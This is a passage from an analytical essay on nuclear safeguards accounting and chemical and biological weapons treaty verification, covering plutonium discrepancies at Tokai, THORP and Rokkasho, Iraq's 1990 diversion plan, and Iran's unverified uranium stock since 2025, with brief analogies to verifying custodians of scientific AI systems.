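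By 1994 the MUF had reached about 69 kilograms. Even if all of it was holdup, a 15 per cent error in measuring it would exceed 10 kilograms, so the IAEA could not rule out with 95 per cent confidence that someone had taken at least one SQ. It asked PNC to cut open the gloveboxes and measure the contents directly. PNC resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute, an advocacy group in Washington, made the discrepancy public that year. PNC then shut down the plant and spent $100 million cleaning out old gloveboxes and installing new ones. In November 1996 it announced that the MUF was below 10 kilograms.

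Most of the missing plutonium had been in the equipment, but the remainder could still have exceeded one SQ. The company took more than two years after the disclosure to reduce the discrepancy to that amount. The IAEA's goal was to detect any diversion of plutonium in this form within one month.

Tokai also had scrap containing, according to press accounts, between 100 and 150 kilograms of plutonium. Moisture and other impurities interfered with the measuring instruments, whose error on heavily contaminated scrap ranged from 10 to 50 per cent. Even with a 10 per cent error, inspectors would have had a 95 per cent chance of noticing a removal from a 150-kilogram stock only if about six SQs were taken. In 1998 the IAEA announced a five-year programme to make the scrap more uniform and therefore easier to measure. Lyman could find no public account of the results.

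The older reprocessing plant at Tokai had the largest gap. In January 2003 Japan acknowledged that since 1977 the plant had recovered 206 kilograms less plutonium than it had expected from estimates for the incoming spent fuel. The shortfall was about 25 SQs, or nearly 3 per cent of all the plutonium the plant was thought to have processed. Strictly, it was a shipper-receiver difference, the gap between what the sender declares and what the recipient measures.

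A few months later Japan explained most of it. It attributed 106 kilograms to liquid waste, 12 to the metal casings of the fuel and 29 to radioactive decay, since some plutonium turns into americium over time. That left 59 kilograms, still more than seven SQs. Kuperman and colleagues question how Japan could arrive at such exact figures when waste and casings are so hard to measure. They don't present evidence that anyone diverted the plutonium, and the IAEA has never accused Japan of hindering inspectors to divert it. But Japan's explanation depended on the same kinds of measurement that had left the accounts unsettled for 26 years.

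### THORP: a leak that took eight months to notice

The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) was at Sellafield, in north-west England. In February 2005 an audit gave a plutonium MUF of 29.6 kilograms. Lyman attributes this figure to Sellafield as a whole, while Kuperman and colleagues attribute it to the site's MOX plant. The operator, British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), said the figure did not mean that any material had left the site, and described THORP's statistical controls as the most advanced in the world.

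Three months later the public learned of a leak at THORP. Dissolved fuel had been spilling from a pipe leading to one of the two tanks where staff first measured incoming material. The 83 cubic metres that spilled contained about 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kilograms of plutonium, or 24 SQs. The leak had started about eight months before anyone noticed the loss, and staff took another month to find it.

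Several safety instruments had malfunctioned. The first sign of the loss came in March 2005, when BNFL's safeguards department noticed an unusual difference between the plutonium declared by the sender and the amount measured at the plant. Accountancy had detected what the safety instruments missed, but seven months later than the one-month goal, and the loss eventually reached 24 times the goal amount.

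Inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, worked to the same one-month criterion, had access to the operator's accounts and ran their own statistical tests, but they did not raise an alarm either. In 2001 BNFL and Euratom staff had announced that near-real-time accountancy, in which the operator updates the balance continually, was "fully operational" at THORP. After the leak, BNFL's review described the accounting system as a tool for overall balances that was never meant to track material as it moved. Lyman calls the earlier claim a bluff. At the least, the case shows that a plant can have a system of the recommended type without setting it up to detect a loss like this one.

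### Rokkasho: a shortfall known in advance

At Rokkasho, unlike at Tokai and THORP, the difficulty was predicted. An international team began designing the plant's safeguards in the 1990s, early enough to build in good instruments. In 2006 Shirley Johnson, who had led the IAEA's safeguards project there, acknowledged that even an overall error of 0.7 to 0.8 per cent would leave the system far from detecting one SQ. Three years later she put the annual plutonium flow at about 8,000 kilograms, so a 1 per cent error would be about 80 kilograms.

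Partly for cost and convenience, the IAEA shares an on-site laboratory with the operator instead of having its own, which Kuperman and colleagues think could allow tampering. An independent laboratory would make the samples more trustworthy, but it would do little to reduce a 1 per cent measurement error.

### A lower bar, and more frequent balances

The IAEA knew that accounting could not detect the loss of one SQ at such plants, so it adopted a relaxed standard, the accountancy verification goal, based on the loss that the instruments at a given plant could be expected to reveal. For a plant the size of Rokkasho, this raised the loss the agency aimed to detect from 8 kilograms to roughly 246. Kuperman and colleagues object that the agency lowered its standard to fit its safeguards when it should have improved the safeguards.

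The relaxed goal at least showed how large a loss a material balance could detect. Lyman reports that it was missing from the criteria the IAEA revised in 1991, and that the agency had apparently stopped using it. Some people took this as a return to stricter accounting. Lyman suspects that the omission also hid an embarrassing number. The expected error for reprocessing is still 1 per cent, so dropping the goal did not make smaller losses detectable.

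Closing the material balance more often is a more substantial response. In near-real-time accountancy, the operator records the inventory and its changes in detail and shares the records with the IAEA almost immediately. If a plant with a yearly flow of 7,500 kilograms closed its balance every week, only about 144 kilograms would pass through between balances. At an error of 1 per cent, σ would be 1.4 kilograms and the detectable loss 4.7 kilograms, well below one SQ. Miller reached a similar conclusion in 1990 for the sudden removal of one SQ.

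The calculation leaves out the plutonium inside the equipment at each weekly cut-off. A full stocktaking of a large plant, including cleaning out the equipment, takes about a week, so staff have to measure this material in place if the plant is to keep running. One measurement system at Rokkasho had an uncertainty of 6 per cent. If the equipment held 50 kilograms at the start and end of the week, and each measurement had an independent standard deviation of 3 kilograms, σ for the weekly balance would rise to 4.5 kilograms and the detectable loss to 15 kilograms, nearly two SQs. That is much better than 246 kilograms but still misses the goal.

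Frequent tests also produce more false alarms. If each test had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, 52 weekly balances would produce two or three a year at a plant where no material had been diverted. Frequent tests are also less useful against a gradual loss, since 8 kilograms spread over a year is only about 150 grams a week. Inspectors can add up the weekly results, but if a badly calibrated instrument reads slightly low every week, its errors add up too.

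Because accounting leaves this gap, the IAEA also uses seals and cameras. Seals on tanks of plutonium solution can reveal an unauthorised withdrawal, and cameras can follow spent fuel from the storage pond to the machine that cuts it up. Neither method requires measuring plutonium to within a fraction of a per cent. But a reprocessing plant has too many pipes, valves and pumps for cameras and seals to cover all of it. Kuperman and colleagues consider them a supplement to better accounting. The IAEA can also make random inspections at short notice, as Johnson recommended for Rokkasho.

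### Enrichment plants, where speed is the difficulty

Enrichment plants have the smallest expected accounting error in percentage terms, and the uranium they normally produce is not usable in a weapon. The worry is that an operator might use a plant to make highly enriched uranium and finish before inspectors return.

Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016), in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, estimated how fast a plant big enough to fuel about 30 large power reactors could produce weapons-grade uranium. In a highly idealised calculation, it could produce about 9 SQs a day until its stock of low-enriched uranium ran out. Less idealised assumptions roughly halved that rate, and the operator would also need time to modify the plant. The researchers offer the figures only as a rough guide to the problem. Even at a tenth of the idealised rate, though, an operator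 would produce an SQ in little more than a day, while the IAEA's published timeliness goal for low-enriched uranium was one year.

More inspectors would not fix this unless they were at the plant full-time. Goldston and colleagues propose instruments that run unattended and report quickly, such as pipe monitors that measure the gas's enrichment and scales that record the weight of every cylinder. The IAEA would send an inspector if a reading was unusual. Operators might welcome the system because they could ship finished cylinders without waiting for an inspector.

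The study stresses that the instruments would need extremely low false alarm rates. Its example plant would have 24 enrichment monitors. If each made one independent decision an hour, together they would make about 210,000 a year, and a false alarm rate of 1 per cent would send inspectors to an honest plant about 2,100 times. Limiting false alarms to one a year would require a rate of about one in 210,000 decisions. Another concern is that the IAEA would share the scales with the operator, so its check would not be fully independent.

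Inspectors can have trouble getting access even where nobody suspects a weapons programme. When they came to Brazil's Resende enrichment plant in 2004, large parts of it were behind walls and coverings that Brazil had put up to protect commercial secrets. The two sides reached an agreement later that year.

### Whether to keep a goal that instruments cannot meet

Expectations of safeguards have been low since the IAEA was founded. According to Nuclear Policy 101, witnesses and lawmakers at US congressional hearings in 1957 and 1958 expected that inspectors would probably discover diversions only some time after they happened. The hearings also established that as much as 10 per cent of nuclear fuel production could go unaccounted for under strict inspection. An error of 1 per cent is good by that standard, but plants are now so large that 1 per cent is enough material for many bombs.

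In *Falling Behind*, Sokolski (2008) wants the IAEA to separate the activities it can safeguard, meaning that it can give timely warning of a diversion, from those it can only monitor. He wants the owners of plants in the second group to pay for closer monitoring and for security as strict as at nuclear-weapons sites. Kuperman and colleagues go further and would postpone new reprocessing and MOX plants until safeguards can meet their goals. Sokolski overstates the problem when he writes that the agency loses track of many weapons' worth of material each year at some plants. With a σ of 75 kilograms, the accounts cannot rule out a loss of that size, which is a serious problem but doesn't show that any material is missing.

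Defenders of the system can point out that accounting is one layer among several. Suppose seals, cameras and surprise inspections together had a 50 per cent chance of catching the removal of one SQ, independent of the annual balance. Adding the balance, with its 6 per cent chance, would raise the total to 53 per cent. The system could then deter a government even though its accounts were nearly useless for a loss of that size. This defence fits poorly with official doctrine. The IAEA (2014), describing its plans for individual states, insisted that accountancy and its verification in the field "will remain at the core" of safeguards.

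The 50 per cent is also an invented figure, and outsiders have little data to replace it with. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington (FDD 2017) complained that the IAEA's annual implementation reports no longer showed whether inspectors had met their minimum goals for quantity and timeliness, although internal guidelines still required them to. Without those results, it is hard to tell whether the system has made up for weak accounting.

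The team that designed Rokkasho's safeguards thought the most important factor in their success was open cooperation between the IAEA, the state and the operator. That fits Japan's record, but it offers little reassurance about a state that intends to cheat.

A detection goal can be well defined and still require more precision than the instruments have. The IAEA's advisers derived the 8 kilograms from what a weapon might require, while the 1 per cent came from what plant chemists could measure, so there was no guarantee that plants could measure precisely enough to meet the goal. Anyone who wanted a similar balance for AI computation would need to know its σ before promising to detect a loss of any particular size.

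## Iraq in 1990-91 and Iran since 2025: the goals tested by states

The weapons-usable material that Iraq had declared in 1990 was fuel for research reactors, which comes in separate pieces that inspectors can count, so measurement error was not the problem. In November, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the IAEA checked the fuel and found no evidence of a breach (London Review of Books, 1991). The inspectors were right about the fuel, but Iraq was running a large undeclared enrichment programme elsewhere and planned to take the fuel for a bomb once they had gone.

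### The programme outside the accounts

As a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iraq had promised to declare all its nuclear material. After the Gulf War of early 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider rights than an ordinary safeguards agreement does. They used them to uncover an enrichment programme that Iraq had expected to produce large amounts of highly enriched uranium by the mid-1990s, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* estimates that if Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, this programme would probably have given it a small nuclear arsenal by then.

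Iraq admitted in 1991 that it had left parts of its nuclear programme undeclared, but insisted that it had always observed its safeguards agreement. *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, part of a British public inquiry, records Iraq's claim to have made half a kilogram of slightly enriched uranium by one method and a negligible amount by another. If that was true, the hidden plants had produced less than a hundredth of a significant quantity (SQ). Measured against a goal expressed in kilograms, they would hardly have counted, even if inspectors had known where to look. The plants were dangerous because of what they could have produced a few years later.

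According to the IAEA's 1992 account, the first post-war inspectors quickly located most of Iraq's declared fuel. Iraqi staff had moved the irradiated fuel out of the Tuwaitha research centre at the height of the bombing and buried it in pits in farmland. They readily showed the inspectors where it was and helped to measure it. After the May 1991 inspection, IAEA officers reported that Iraq had not diverted any of the fuel.

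### A bomb between two inspections

The plan for the fuel became public only in August 1995, shortly after Husayn Kamil, a senior regime figure, defected. According to the Los Angeles Times (1995), Iraq wanted a weapon by April 1991 to use against the US-led forces gathering in the Gulf. The Federation of American Scientists, drawing on UN and IAEA documents, recounts that Iraq started the crash programme in late summer 1990 and was ready to begin work on the fuel by January 1991. *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* (Middle East Policy Council) reports that Iraqi officials later admitted they had intended to divert all their highly enriched uranium after the November inspection. The war stopped the project before they had diverted any.

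These dates imply that Iraq either expected several months without an inspection or did not mind what inspectors found once the work had begun. If Iraq had started work on the fuel in January and inspectors had returned in February, they would have found fuel missing about two months before the weapon was due.

Accounts differ on how much enriched uranium Iraq had. The Middle East Policy Council lists almost 14 kilograms of fresh fuel enriched to 50 per cent, 11.9 kilograms of lightly irradiated uranium at 93 per cent, and almost half a kilogram more at 93 per cent. Together these would contain about 18.5 kilograms of uranium-235, or three-quarters of an SQ. The Federation of American Scientists puts the irradiated fuel alone at 35.6 kilograms of uranium-235, or 1.4 SQs, but considers that part hard to use quickly. Even if the fresh fuel had been pure uranium-235, it would have been only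 about 0.6 SQ.

The size of the stock may help to explain the gap between visits. *A return to transparent safeguards reporting* (Heinonen, 2017) describes the rules of 2000, under which the IAEA assessed its timeliness for the periods when a plant held at least 1 SQ. If similar rules applied in 1990, a stock of fresh fuel smaller than 1 SQ would not have required monthly checks. The case also supports critics who think the SQs are too large, because Iraq hoped to build at least one weapon from a stock that may have been smaller than 1 SQ, though it may not have been able to do so.

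### From missing kilograms to steps on a path

In 1993 the IAEA began Programme 93+2, which was meant to work out within two years how to detect undeclared activities. The agency could introduce some measures under its existing agreements, such as swabbing declared plants for traces of material that should not be there. Others required new legal rights, so in 1997 the Board of Governors approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which states can accept in addition to their safeguards agreements.

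A state that accepts the protocol must tell the IAEA about parts of its nuclear industry that earlier declarations largely left out, including uranium mines, fuel-cycle research and workshops that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can ask to visit such places, typically with 24 hours' notice. The protocol gives them more places to look and more information to compare, but it has no equivalent of the SQ or the one-month goal. It is also voluntary, so a government in Iraq's position in 1990 could have declined it.

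The IAEA uses the additional information in acquisition path analysis. Analysts begin with the materials, plants and skills the state is known to have. They list the plausible paths to 1 SQ, starting with declared fuel, misuse of a declared plant or an undeclared plant. They then estimate how long each step would take and decide which steps inspectors should try to detect. Under the state-level concept, the IAEA plans inspections for the state as a whole and attaches its detection targets to steps on these paths.

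If the chances of detecting the steps are independent, the chance of detecting a path with three steps is:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

Suppose a state could take declared fuel and then carry out two hidden steps, or follow a path with three hidden steps. Using invented figures, say inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of noticing that the fuel is missing and a 10 per cent chance of noticing each hidden step. They can spend extra money on checking the fuel, which would raise the first chance to 90 per cent, or on looking for hidden activities, which would raise the chance of noticing each hidden step to 30 per cent.

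| Use of the extra money | Path from declared fuel | Hidden path |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 27% |
| More checks on the declared fuel | 92% | 27% |
| More effort to find hidden steps | 76% | 66% |

A government that knew these odds would choose the hidden path in all three cases. Better checks on the fuel would therefore leave the chance of catching it at 27 per cent, while more effort to find hidden steps would raise that chance to 66 per cent. This is the best argument for tailoring inspections to each state, since the weakest path differs between countries. Tailoring also saves effort in states where the IAEA has found no sign of undeclared activities.

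However, the percentages for hidden steps cannot be calculated as they can for sealed cans. An inspector who draws 126 cans from a vault of 500 can work out the chance of finding a diversion, but no one has a list of all hidden enrichment plants from which to work out what share inspectors find. The 10% and 30% in the example would have to come from expert judgement, and a government that disliked the resulting inspections would have grounds to dispute them.

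### The scores the IAEA stopped publishing

In 2017 Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, complained that the agency's annual implementation reports no longer showed whether inspectors had met their goals. He compared the reports for 2000, 2010 and 2015 to show what information had been dropped. The safeguards statement that the IAEA issues to the public is even less detailed than those reports.

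For 2000, the IAEA reported separately how often it met the quantity and timeliness components of its inspection goals. It fully met the timeliness goals at 85 per cent of plants with direct-use material. By 2010 it gave a single score for each group of plants. The 2010 column below sums the figures for four groups of states.

| Type of plant | Quantity goal fully met, 2000 | Timeliness goal fully met, 2000 | Objectives met, 2010 |
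|---|---|---|---|
| Reprocessing | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 7 of 8 |
| Enrichment | 6 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 11 of 14 |
| Conversion and fuel fabrication | 34 of 38 | 38 of 38 | 41 of 52 |

For 2015 the IAEA gave the number of inspections and the days spent on them, but no scores.

The 2000 figures are hard to reconcile with Roberts's conclusion that the IAEA rarely met its timeliness goals, unless performance fell sharply over the next decade or he was applying a stricter test. The IAEA's own test left room for a stricter one. It counted a goal as fully met when inspectors had completed the checks in its criteria, even though at a large reprocessing plant those checks could not have revealed the loss of one SQ in the annual balance. It also counted timeliness as partly met if inspectors had done the work in more than 70 per cent of the required intervals. The scores therefore measure whether inspectors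 did the work they had planned, and are a much weaker guide to what they would have detected.

They were still useful. Heinonen accepts that some of the change came with the move to tailored inspections. But he argues that, as the IAEA relies more on qualitative information, it needs a solid system for verifying material and must show that the system works. Confidentiality need not prevent this, because the report for 2000 analysed each failure without naming the country or the plant.

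The inspection counts give some idea of how the IAEA redirected its effort. Inspections at enrichment plants in states without an Additional Protocol, including Iran, rose from 73 in 2010 to 249 in 2015, while the number of such plants rose from 9 to 11.

### Iran's 440.9 kilograms

In Iran the IAEA had already counted the material and had a deadline for checking it again. Israel began bombing the country's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June. In its November 2025 report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent on the day the attacks began, the figure newspapers usually quote. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it, and the agency estimated the rest.

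Multiplying each mass by its enrichment gives the most uranium-235 it could contain, which the table converts to SQs.

| Uranium hexafluoride enriched up to | Uranium | Uranium-235, at most | SQs, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 440.9 kg | 264.5 kg | 10.6 |
| 20% | 184.1 kg | 36.8 kg | 1.5 |
| 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 301.2 kg | 4.0 |
| 2% | 2,391.1 kg | 47.8 kg | 0.6 |

The first row agrees with *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, a Reuters report in Dawn, which put the stock at enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The 8 kilograms that inspectors had not verified come to only about 0.2 SQ. The second row depends on whether the uranium counts as highly enriched. At exactly 20 per cent it does, but just below that level the larger SQ applies and the same stock amounts to about half an SQ.

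On 30 July 2025, 47 days after the bombing began, the IAEA wrote to Iran that verification was overdue because the agency's timeliness goal for highly enriched uranium was one month. The agency evidently still used this goal, although its glossary no longer lists it.

By then the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors for safety reasons, and Iran had passed a law suspending cooperation. Access returned slowly. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in August, and in September the IAEA and Iran agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. By mid-November inspectors had also visited four facilities at one site in Tehran, but none of the bombed plants. On 20 November, after the Board passed another resolution, Iran declared the Cairo agreement void. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA once more stopped its inspections.

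The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (4 June 2026) reports that the agency had inspected Bushehr that week. Elsewhere it could not determine the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile, how many centrifuges Iran had, or whether enrichment continued. It was still studying commercial satellite images. In February these had shown regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium, but they could not show what the vehicles were carrying.

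Little had changed by the report of 13 November 2026. The agency was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Inspectors had been to Bushehr twice in three months but had received no information about the status of any other declared plant. Seventeen months had passed, compared with a goal of one month.

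### Why a missed deadline is not proof

The IAEA says it has lost "continuity of knowledge" of the uranium at the bombed sites. Inspectors do not remeasure everything on each visit. They can rely on an unbroken record of seals, camera images and declared movements to show that a container they have verified still holds what they measured. If the record breaks, the old measurement no longer establishes what is there now. The IAEA was inspecting Iranian plants almost daily before June 2025, but it can no longer treat the 432.9 kilograms it had verified as the current amount.

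Restoring that knowledge may be difficult even if Iran cooperates. One SQ is about 42 kilograms of uranium at 60 per cent, so inspectors would have to account for more than 90 per cent of the 440.9 kilograms to bring the unexplained remainder below one SQ. Bombing may have buried or scattered some of it. A similar exercise at Tokai took years, even though the site had not been bombed and the operator eventually cooperated.

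Heinonen notes that failure to meet an inspection goal "does not in itself constitute evidence of diversion", and that the IAEA's practice was to look for the cause and seek a correction. In Iran, part of the cause was that the IAEA's inspectors had left because of the bombing. According to the IAEA's September 2025 report, Iran's foreign minister wrote on the first day of the attacks that his country would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear materials. The agency replied that Iran must declare any transfer. Iraq had moved fuel under bombardment in 1991 and later led inspectors to it, so an undeclared move in wartime does not necessarily mean diversion.

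The more likely an innocent government is to refuse inspectors access, the less a refusal suggests diversion. Suppose an analyst initially gives diversion a 10 per cent chance and thinks a government that had diverted material would refuse 95 per cent of the time. If innocent governments refuse only 5 per cent of the time, as they might in peacetime, a refusal raises the chance of diversion to 68 per cent. If the threat of further attack would lead 60 per cent of innocent governments to refuse, a refusal raises that chance to only 15 per cent. These figures are illustrative, but they show why the same missed deadline would be far more alarming in a country at peace.

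A 15 per cent chance that a government has diverted ten significant quantities (SQs) would still be serious. The IAEA did not need to accuse Iran of diversion to demand access in its letter of July 2025, because a missed deadline gives an inspector a reason to insist, and that reason gets stronger with time. The IAEA says that the longer it goes without checking the stock, the greater the risk that it can give no assurance about it.

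### A plant without an address

On 12 June 2025, the day before the first attack, Iran told the IAEA of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency arranged to inspect it the next day, but the bombing prevented the visit. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Inspectors can't apply a quantity goal or a one-month deadline to a plant they can't find, even if it is on the list of declared plants.

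Iran had made such surprises more likely in 2021, when it stopped applying a rule that requires a state to report a new nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one. The older rule normally required notice only 180 days before the plant was due to receive nuclear material. Iran also stopped applying the Additional Protocol that year, and until it resumes, the IAEA will not offer credible assurance that the country has no undeclared material or activities. Inspectors have had no access since 2021 to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges, so even before the war they could not tell how many centrifuges Iran might have installed elsewhere.

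Meeting every goal at the declared plants would not have removed this uncertainty, just as counting Iraq's reactor fuel did not remove it in 1990. The custodian of a scientific AI could create the same problem by running a second, undeclared copy. An outside inspector might check every session on the declared machine within a day and still know nothing about the copy. To find it, the inspector would need other information, such as records of chip purchases or electricity use, and the right to visit places the custodian had not listed.

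### What happens after detection

On 31 May 2025, the IAEA reported on Iran's past undeclared nuclear work. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*, the agency presented clear evidence that Iran had violated its safeguards obligations but found no evidence of a current illicit weapons programme. The association argued that these findings supported a new nuclear deal. On 12 June, the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance, and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

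The Board's own response was much slower. It twice put off reporting Iran to the UN Security Council to leave room for a change of course (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). It voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, nearly fifteen months after its finding (Murphy, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The concerns behind the finding had already been outstanding for more than six years when the Board made it. For comparison, the IAEA estimates that a fully prepared state could turn highly enriched uranium compounds into weapon components in one to three weeks.

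No rule specifies what should follow a finding of non-compliance. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* notes that neither the treaty nor the safeguards agreements define non-compliance, and that the Board has never agreed on a definition, presumably so that it can treat unusual cases differently. This leaves room for diplomacy, but also leaves states unable to predict whether a finding will lead to more talks, sanctions or an attack.

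Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* (2025) during the first bombing campaign. He supports an international inspectorate with access to large data centres and enough credibility for rival governments to trust its findings. He thought the real IAEA largely had both access and credibility, and that nobody seriously doubted its main conclusions about Iran, yet "bombs are still falling." He argues that such an inspectorate could help governments that want to keep common rules, but could not tell them what to do about a government that doesn't.

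Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem, which is that inspectors can observe large-scale enrichment much more easily than a decision to build a weapon. The United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had made that decision. His AI example is a company that quietly switches off a safety feature. Similarly, a custodian could change the threshold on its guardrail, and an inspector who confirmed where the computers were and how heavily staff used them might not notice. He adds that the time between a decision and a dangerous result could be months for AI, or possibly hours or less, and that nobody yet knows. If it is hours, a one-day delay in detection would leave no time to respond.

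Since he wrote, the war has shown that a response can also destroy the means of detection. The agency that inspected Iranian plants almost daily until June 2025 can now visit only Bushehr. According to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*, Iran, Russia and China told the Board in November 2026 that full inspections could resume only after the attacks and threats ended and Iran received credible guarantees against further military action. The four Western governments replied that no state can suspend its safeguards agreement on its own. Their legal position is stronger because the agreement remains in force, but inspectors have not returned to the bombed plants.

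## The chemical and biological weapons treaties: amounts in one, none in the other

The IAEA could tell Iran how much uranium it wanted to see and when the inspection was overdue. Such figures are harder to set for chemical and biological weapons, because many of their ingredients have ordinary uses in factories and hospitals, and living organisms also reproduce. The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, bans a whole class of weapons without stating any amounts. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 gives many amounts, but none works like a significant quantity (SQ).

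### Three lists and a ceiling of one tonne

The chemical treaty has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its inspectors concentrate on chemicals in three lists called schedules. According to UK government guidance for companies (2016), the lists roughly reflect how much commercial use a chemical has and how relevant it is to chemical warfare. Schedule 1 covers chemicals that states have developed or used as weapons and that have little other use, along with some close relatives and precursors. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk.

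The strictest limits are in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*. A state may hold these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, such as testing gas masks. It may hold no more than 1 tonne in total at any time and acquire no more than 1 tonne in any year. Most production must take place at a single small plant that the state has approved, but other approved sites may each make up to 10 kilograms a year.

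For Schedules 2 and 3, the treaty sets an amount above which a state must declare a site and a higher amount above which inspectors may visit, but no national ceiling. These thresholds come from the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* and *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*.

| Chemicals | Declaration required above | Inspection possible above |
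|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, part A, marked with an asterisk | 1 kg a year | 10 kg a year |
| Schedule 2, part A, others | 100 kg a year | 1 tonne a year |
| Schedule 2, part B | 1 tonne a year | 10 tonnes a year |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |

States must also declare many plants that make organic chemicals not on any of the lists. The threshold is 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes for a chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, according to a summary by the NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty. Many of these plants could switch to making something more dangerous.

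### Ceilings are not detection goals

The 1-tonne ceiling is a legal limit, so a government that holds 1.2 tonnes of a nerve agent has broken the treaty, whatever its reasons. The IAEA's 8 kilograms of plutonium is a goal for inspectors, and a state may lawfully own many times that amount if it declares the material.

The ceiling makes more sense as a limit on armies. The countries that admitted to having chemical weapons when they joined the treaty declared more than 70,000 tonnes of chemical agents in total, so a government restricted to 1 tonne could not have rebuilt an arsenal of that kind. The ceiling is not an estimate of how much is safe, since far less than a tonne of a nerve agent could kill a large number of people, and a government that kept to the limit could still have had enough for an assassination or a terrorist attack.

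Inspectors at the single small plant check that the state has declared its production correctly and that the total stays within 1 tonne. The treaty requires on-site inspections and monitoring instruments there, but leaves the number and timing of visits to a judgement about risk. It sets no deadline or required probability for detecting a diversion.

Schedule 3 plants are even further from nuclear accounting. Their operators report production in broad ranges, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. A plant that made 1,500 tonnes would report the same range as one that made 9,500, so nobody could use these reports to calculate a useful figure for material unaccounted for (MUF). Inspectors at these plants mainly confirm that no one is making Schedule 1 chemicals there.

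The treaty caps the number of inspections any one country can receive each year at Schedule 3 plants and plants making unlisted organic chemicals. The cap is 3 plus 5 per cent of the declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 60 such sites could receive up to six inspections. If every site were equally likely to be chosen, each would have at most a 10 per cent chance of a visit that year. In a country with 1,000 sites, the chance would be at most 2 per cent. The chance of detecting a violation would be lower still, because inspectors might not find it during a visit.

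These percentages are lower than the IAEA's 90 per cent for a vault of sealed cans, but chemical inspectors oversee a huge civilian industry in which nearly all the plants do legitimate work. A regime for scientific AI might face the same problem if many organisations had such systems, whereas inspectors could look much more closely at a single custodian.

### The purpose rule

Inspectors use the schedules to decide where to look, but Article II of the treaty, published by the OPCW, defines what is banned. It counts all toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons unless the holder intends them for a permitted purpose and their "types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include industry, agriculture, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement, and military uses that don't depend on poisoning people.

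Chlorine is on none of the three lists. A city may store tonnes of it to treat drinking water, but a single cylinder becomes a chemical weapon if someone intends to drop it on a town. The rule also covers chemicals that nobody has yet thought to list. In 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a nerve agent from a family missing from Schedule 1. Member states added the family to the list the following year, but using these agents as weapons was already illegal.

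The rule also mentions amounts because intentions are easy to misstate. The NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions* describes the reference to amounts as an objective element that protects against abuse of the test of intent. Suppose a government says it needs a toxic chemical to make a medicine. If the country's patients use 50 kilograms a year and the government has bought 20 tonnes, inspectors have grounds to question the explanation without knowing what any official was thinking.

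The calculation needs an estimate of legitimate demand, which inspectors would have to make separately for each chemical and country. That is more work than applying one table to everybody. It also requires judgement, and a government could dispute the result. But the calculation lets inspectors question an amount even when no treaty sets a limit.

A similar rule for an AI custodian could ban all questions asked to support weapons work, whatever their subject, and require the types and number of questions to fit the declared purpose. A vaccine institute might reasonably ask thousands of questions about a dangerous virus, but a laboratory that had declared battery research would find the same questions much harder to explain.

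### Why the biological treaty has no amounts

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention has a rule much like the purpose rule. It prohibits biological agents and toxins of "types and in quantities" that have no justification for preventing disease, for protection or for other peaceful purposes. It doesn't specify an amount for any agent or toxin, and the treaty created no inspectorate to apply the rule. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, against the United States and Ukraine, and the Council did not approve the investigation Russia wanted.

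A fixed amount would be hard to justify for anything that grows. With enough nutrients, a culture that doubles every hour grows about a millionfold in twenty hours, turning a milligram into a kilogram. If inspectors set a goal of detecting the loss of a kilogram, someone could take a trace too small to measure and grow the rest elsewhere. Lowering the goal to a milligram would not help, because the original culture could also grow back to its earlier size. Plutonium does not grow, so if someone takes 8 kilograms from a plant, the stolen amount stays at 8 kilograms and the plant's stock stays 8 kilograms short.

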